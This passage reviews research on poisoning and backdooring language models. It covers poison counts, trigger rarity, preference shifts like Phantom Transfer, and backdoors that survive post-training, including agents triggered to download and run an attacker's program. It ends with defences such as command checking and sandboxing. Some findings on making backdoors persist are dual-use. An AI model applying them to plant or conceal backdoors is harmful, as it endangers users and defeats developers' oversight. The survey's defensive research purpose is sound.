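During fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that switches the model's output to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

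The amount of clean data may still have a slight effect. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results, with the required number of poisoned examples growing as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By those formulas, an attack on a dataset 100 times larger needs about three more poisoned examples with Llama and five more with GPT-3.5. Small changes in the fitted data could have produced different formulas, so these numbers show only that the dependence is weak.

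The training settings had a much larger effect. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5's step size by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 documents is therefore specific to a particular behaviour and training procedure.

Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well if the step size stayed constant, but not if it had shrunk almost to zero by then. Twenty examples could be enough at the start but were not enough at the end, which remains unexplained. Some earlier clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison, even though clean fine-tuning could not completely remove an existing backdoor.

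### Does the trigger have to be rare?

A plausible explanation for these results is that clean data seldom contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learns about it. Consider a very simple model that predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in training. Suppose $m$ poisoned documents contain the trigger followed by gibberish, and a share $r$ of the $N$ clean documents contain it followed by normal text. The model predicts gibberish with probability

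$$\frac{m}{m + rN}.$$

With 250 poisoned documents, this gives:

| Clean documents | Trigger in no clean document | Trigger in one clean document per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 96% |
| 100 million | 100% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 20% |

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is, but if it occurs even occasionally, that number has to grow with the dataset. SpamBayes worked much the same way, which is why poison moved the scores of uncommon words more than those of common ones.

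This explanation is still a hypothesis, since a neural network is not a table of counts, but the design of the Llama experiment fits it. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and these refusals opposed the attack most directly. They increased the number of harmless instructions to 100,000, but these provided little training signal against a rule about harmful requests.

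*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found that about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, whether the trigger was a rare word or an everyday one. Under the simplest version of the hypothesis, an everyday word should have needed more poisoned examples as the dataset grew. But the word came at the end of a harmful request, and clean data would rarely contain that combination, so perhaps the combination has to be rare rather than the word itself.

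Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently in 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent. The trigger was a particular year in the date given to the model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor reliably, even when poison was 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Clean examples, which showed ordinary behaviour in other years, kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned data.

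In those runs, whether the model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples, and whether the behaviour stayed hidden depended on their share of the training data. Chance also mattered near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with nearly equal training losses but attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

Training on clean text without the trigger slowly weakens a backdoor, as it did in Pythia. In the pretraining experiments, a poisoned document appeared on average once every 48 million tokens for the smallest model on its usual amount of data and once every billion tokens for the largest. If the models had forgotten quickly, the wider gaps should have raised the number of poisoned documents needed, but they didn't. Either forgetting is slow enough that the gaps don't matter, or larger models forget less.

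*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) focuses more on how networks learn. Let $\pi$ be the poison rate within the attacked class and $\alpha$ the trigger's strength, or how far it shifts an input. A linear classifier adjusts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input is shifted by $\alpha$, so its score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that can learn a new squared feature builds a trigger detector with a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The feature's value on a triggered input is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the effect on the score grows as $\pi\alpha^4$.

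If the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong for the other model. This may help explain why small amounts of poison can have a large effect on neural networks. It doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows, because the poison rate still matters in this theory and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger datasets. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it includes a poison rate but no number of poisoned examples. None of these experiments tested the rare-trigger hypothesis directly by putting the trigger, followed by normal text, into varying numbers of clean documents.

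### How far the 250 documents reach

The main pretraining result covers one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in the study. At that scale, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.000003% of the training data, and nobody has published a test of whether they would still work.

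Harder behaviours may need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cut the poison for a backdoor in a command-line agent from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The backdoor's success rate after post-training fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, though with only one seed. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the result was much weaker than in the gibberish experiments, despite using ten times as many poisoned documents.

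The attacker in these experiments also knew that every poisoned document would reach the model, whereas real attackers first have to get their text past crawlers and filters. Anthropic argues that getting into the dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. That argument may not hold if the pieces of a long page land in the same few batches, because the results on density suggest that the model would learn less from them than from the same text scattered across many pages.

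### Shifting a general preference

The results were different for Phantom Transfer, the attack that gives a model a hidden liking for a chosen subject. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model, to favour Catholicism. They found that doubling the number of poisoned examples without changing their share of the data brought no improvement, as 2,000 mixed with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

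The simple counting model gives a reason to expect this. Because the attack has no trigger, the clean examples show how the model should answer the same kinds of question that the poisoned examples cover. In effect, every clean example counts against the poison, and the formula becomes $m/(m+N)$, which is 40% for both mixtures.

The kind of example also mattered. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made the model name Catholicism as its favourite more than half the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts, it did so less than 20% of the time. Open-ended answers leave more room for a slant in wording, so the same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects.

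The two sets of experiments differ in more than the trigger, so they do not establish that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples and general preferences on their share. The poison in Phantom Transfer is subtle, while the gibberish and the German text are obvious. Phantom Transfer also has a triggered version, but its main experiments used a single mixture, half poisoned and half clean. Varying the number and the share for that version would show whether adding a trigger is enough to change which one matters.

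False medical claims probably resemble a general preference more than a backdoor. Training data that contains invented claims about vaccines also contains accurate articles about them, and a larger crawl brings in more of both. If so, Alber and colleagues were right to increase the number of false articles with the size of the dataset, although they had not tested whether this was necessary. The effect would depend on the false articles' share of the text about vaccines, which can be substantial even when their share of the whole dataset is tiny. For a drug that few pages mention, a handful of false articles might be the majority.

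### Damage to overall quality

An attacker or a careless data supplier may also make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how this damage grows with the poison rate $\varepsilon$. They pretrained models similar to OLMo, an open language model, on data with different amounts of poison and measured how much higher their perplexity on clean text was than that of matching models trained without poison.

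Standard theory predicts that small amounts of poison do very little harm. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, the loss on clean data is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and the loss on poison is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac12\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The clean loss there is $\varepsilon^2/2$, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage.

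The same reasoning applies to any number of parameters if the losses are smooth and the clean model sits at the bottom of a well-defined valley. The poison moves the parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$. Here $H$ is the curvature of the clean training loss, and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses. The bottom of a valley is flat, so the first-order effect on clean loss is zero and the damage is about

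$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g,$$

where $G$ is the curvature of the clean test loss. If training stops before the model reaches the bottom, a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ appears too, but smooth theory still gives only whole-number powers.

The measured damage was close to $C\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$, rather than following the square law. The exponent changed during training, and it was higher for larger models when each model had trained for a length suited to its size.

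To explain such exponents, Halder and colleagues modeled heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. The chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ makes extreme values more common. The learner caps the influence of every example at a level $\tau$, much as Huber's estimator does. Lowering the cap weakens each poisoned example but also discards information from large clean ones. The best cap therefore depends on the poison rate, which produces the fractional exponents.

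The result also depends on how much data the learner has for each parameter. If data are scarce, a parameter may depend on only a few examples. A poisoned example then affects few parameters but can throw each of them off by an amount proportional to $\tau$, so its contribution to the squared error is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$. Adding the loss from capping gives

$$K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2.$$

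The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$, and the damage is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. For $q = 4$, the damage exponent is $4/6 \approx 0.67$.

With plentiful data, every parameter depends on many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The poison shifts each parameter by an average of about $\varepsilon\tau$, and squaring comes after the averaging:

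$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2.$$

Now the best cap is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 4$, the damage exponent is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

These exponents imply very different benefits from cleaning a dataset:

| Theory, with $q = 4$ for heavy tails | Exponent | Reduction in damage from removing 99% of the poison |
|---|---|---|
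| Smooth losses | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Heavy tails, plentiful data | 1.5 | 1,000 times |
| Heavy tails, scarce data | 0.67 | about 22 times |

Simulations of the simplified model matched both heavy-tail formulas. The value $q = 4$ is an example, not a measurement of language data. Language models don't cap each example in this way. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has the same effect, because a model whose training stops early has barely begun to learn along the flattest directions of its loss. They found signs of the required heavy tail in the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model, but they call the connection a modelling hypothesis.

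Their runs also used more poison than most backdoor experiments. In the theory, the exponent can change from the one for plentiful data to the one for scarce data when the poison rate becomes very small, so a curve measured at high rates may underestimate the damage from trace amounts of poison.

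## 2024–2026: Which poisoned behaviour survives later training

Developers control post-training data much more closely than web text, so they can reasonably hope that clean post-training will remove whatever an attacker planted during pretraining.

In the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they used ordinary pretraining text and did not try realistic post-training. Short tests of clean training can also mislead. One of their backdoors faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found that backdoors could survive clean safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, a stage that someone who only posts text on the web cannot access.

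### Four attacks on pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (October 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

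| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

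The gibberish attack worked about as well at a poison rate of 0.01%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments held about 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues at first concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor for harmful requests, but they withdrew that explanation in the conference version (2025). Their models had never reliably given coherent harmful answers after the trigger, even before safety training, so there was little to overwrite. They suggest that this behaviour may need more poisoned data than the others. It may also need more capable models, since theirs had trained on only about 5% of the text used in a full training run of OLMo, the open model they copied.

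### A preference for one company

In a July 2026 experiment, Graf and colleagues measured poisoned behaviour both before and after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean chat and safety data.

The test used 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies. It measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the figure was in models poisoned at a rate of 0.1%.

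| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. With so few questions, the difference between the two largest models could easily be chance.

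Fine-tuning removed more of the poisoned preference from the larger models, even though they had seen more poison. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a 0.1% poison rate the smallest model saw about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest saw 52 million. At a rate of 0.01%, the largest model saw about 5.2 million, twice as many as the smallest model saw at 0.1%. Its preference shifted by 18.7 points before fine-tuning, almost exactly as much as the smallest model's, but only 3.3 points remained afterwards.

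The poison's format also mattered. The figures above come from text with speaker labels, like a transcript of a conversation with an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but the effect vanished afterwards (−0.3 points). The smallest model still showed a shift of 9.0 points after fine-tuning. Text without labels is harder to filter out and looks more like a real website comment, so this result is mildly reassuring about poisoning through such comments.

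The test compared probabilities for prepared answers, so it doesn't measure how often the finished model would recommend Boeing to users who ask about aircraft.

### Backdoors in command-line agents

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied a more dangerous behaviour and found the opposite relationship with model size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made an agent write a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

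All the poison was in the pretraining data. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 clean examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, a kind of file path likely to occur on a targeted organisation's computers. With an ordinary-text trigger, users activate the backdoor while making normal requests, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the poisoning.

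The researchers ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the malicious command, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This makes the attack look far more reliable than it is on a single attempt, so the table also gives the single-attempt success rate. Each figure is the mean of three training runs at a poison rate of 0.1%, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

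| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
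| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The successes clustered on certain requests. In the strongest run with the rare trigger, single attempts succeeded 4.0% of the time. If every request had the same 4% chance, about 73% of requests ($1 - 0.96^{32}$) would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. The backdoor probably worked quite often on a minority of requests and almost never on the rest.

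Unpoisoned agents never wrote the malicious command. When given similar requests without the trigger, poisoned agents wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as unpoisoned agents on standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor in the 1.7-billion-parameter models more effective. It raised the ordinary trigger's success rate, counted over 32 attempts, from 2.9% straight after pretraining to 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives requests and writes commands. After fine-tuning taught it that format, it could act on what it had learned from the poison. DPO then barely changed the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly, to 51.9%. A test of the pretrained model might therefore miss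 a backdoor that clean fine-tuning later brings out.

These results are for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tested documents that showed examples of an assistant following the rule. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on examples had a success rate of 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for stated rules. They hypothesise that a stated rule becomes something the model believes and can apply in any format, while examples teach a way of responding that later training on conversations replaces.

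The two sets of documents also differed in format and variety, so the experiment does not prove this explanation. Examples can be enough for a simple behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues used them to plant their lasting gibberish backdoor. Stated rules can be hard to filter out of training data, because they can look like normal technical writing and contain no suspicious transcripts.

### Half a million documents

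A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. This estimate comes from Hu and colleagues' run with less poison, in which 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens, a rate 200 times lower.

Hu and colleagues' documents were short, which explains part of the difference. By the same arithmetic, they averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate after 32 attempts was 1.4%. In five other runs, across all three model sizes and both triggers, 250 of the short documents produced no successes.

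Each of these runs with less poison used only one seed. Hu and colleagues compared them with one of their three runs at the 0.1% rate, which happened to be the strongest, with a success rate of 20.0% against a three-run mean of 10.5%. Cutting the poison by a factor of 200 reduced success by a factor of 14 relative to that run, but by a factor of less than three relative to the weakest run, at 3.8%.

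The intermediate rate of 0.01% gave 0.8%, lower than the result with a twentieth as much poison. Both reduced amounts did worse than the weakest run at 0.1%, so less poison probably weakens the attack, but how quickly is unclear from these runs. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%. The three models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents reached at most 9.4%.

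Random seeds also matter for defenders. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the smallest agent ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across three runs at the same poison rate. A developer who trains one small pilot model and finds no backdoor therefore cannot conclude that the dataset is safe.

### What clean fine-tuning erases

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning take less compute to study, because researchers don't have to pretrain a model for each test. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it on clean programming tasks. Before this training, the backdoor worked in 100% of tests. Clean fine-tuning reduced that to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After further training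 with reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model was tested 100 times, so a change of one point is a single test.

Reinforcement learning may do little to remove a backdoor because it rewards the agent for completing tasks, and the clean tasks never contain the trigger. The calculation behind gradient matching also applies to clean training in general, which weakens a backdoor when the clean gradient opposes the backdoor's, barely changes it when the two gradients are nearly unrelated, and can strengthen it when they are similar.

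*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two backdoors that both worked in 100% of tests at first. After clean fine-tuning, the one whose gradient was more similar to the clean task's still worked every time, while the other worked 70% of the time. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they conflicted less with the clean data, and also when they started out stronger. An attacker who trained the model further to exploit this raised the backdoor's final success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%.

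This attacker controls the model itself, and so has far more power than someone who plants text on the web. Still, the results show why clean data alone does not make later training a defence. The data also has to train the model against the planted behaviour, and it is hard for a developer to choose such data without knowing what that behaviour is.

### Do larger models keep more?

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the preference, while Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger agents. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies cover mostly different model sizes. Nearly all the decline in Graf and colleagues' experiment occurred between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million.

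The trigger is the most obvious difference. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean conversations can easily counteract it, but they are unlikely to counteract a rule tied to a rare string. This explanation fits both studies. But Zhang and colleagues planted both kinds of behaviour in models of the same five sizes, and size did not clearly explain how well either the gibberish or the preferences survived; it clearly helped only with repeating the prompt. Copying a long prompt or writing a working command takes some skill, which small models may lack, while preferring one company's name takes almost none. Size might therefore help an attack by making the model more capable, with or without a trigger.

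The amount of poison does not explain the conflict either. Hu and colleagues gave every size the same amount, and Graf and colleagues gave their larger models more, which should have helped the preference survive. However, because Hu and colleagues used the same dataset for every size, their smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on 25. They also ran tests in which the dataset grew with the model. With the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents in each dataset, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. One seed per size is too few to establish a trend, but these runs don't support the claim that larger models are always more vulnerable.

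The later training differed too. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on chat and safety data, which may include questions quite similar to the poisoned ones. About half of Hu and colleagues' main fine-tuning data was terminal work, which taught the agent the skill the backdoor needed. The measurements are also hard to compare. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues counted commands the finished agent wrote.

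Backdoors planted by fine-tuning do not settle the question either, since Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters.

A good test would plant the same preference in two sets of models, one that always favours the attacker's company and one that does so only after a trigger. Both sets would have the same model sizes, number of poisoned documents, clean data and fine-tuning, and the researchers would measure probabilities and written answers before and after each stage. If larger models kept more of the triggered preference and less of the general one, the trigger would explain the conflict. If larger models kept less of both, the cause would more likely be the skill the agents' task required or their fine-tuning data.

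Because results vary so much between seeds, each combination would need at least three runs. Two versions at four sizes would take 24 pretraining runs, plus unpoisoned models for comparison. This is expensive but feasible, since Hu and colleagues pretrained each 4-billion-parameter model in four and a half days on 16 GPUs.

Even that experiment would fall far short of the scale of the largest commercial models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end. Developers could then learn whether their post-training removes any of these backdoors, without waiting for an attack.

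### Checking sources and limiting actions

Hu and colleagues argue that agent developers should treat the source of pretraining data as part of the agent's security, because post-training may not remove the poison. They recommend preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison. But they don't expect this to be enough, because a small amount of poison can work, so a filter has to catch nearly all of it, and a rule stated in ordinary prose is hard to detect. Removing an ordinary-text trigger from users' requests would also remove information the agent needs.

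They therefore consider it more practical to limit what a deployed agent may do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command to cause this kind of damage, and another program can check that command before it runs. The agent can work in an isolated environment with only the permissions its task requires. An operator can allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones such as running a downloaded program. These measures would also help if an attacker used a malicious web page to trick an unpoisoned agent.

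Such limits work best against the kind of backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which always produces nearly the same conspicuous command. They do not stop a chatbot from recommending one company too often, because its answer is only text. A backdoored coding agent might also add a subtle security flaw to a program it has permission to edit, and no single command would look wrong. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a behaviour like that, which has to adapt to each program.
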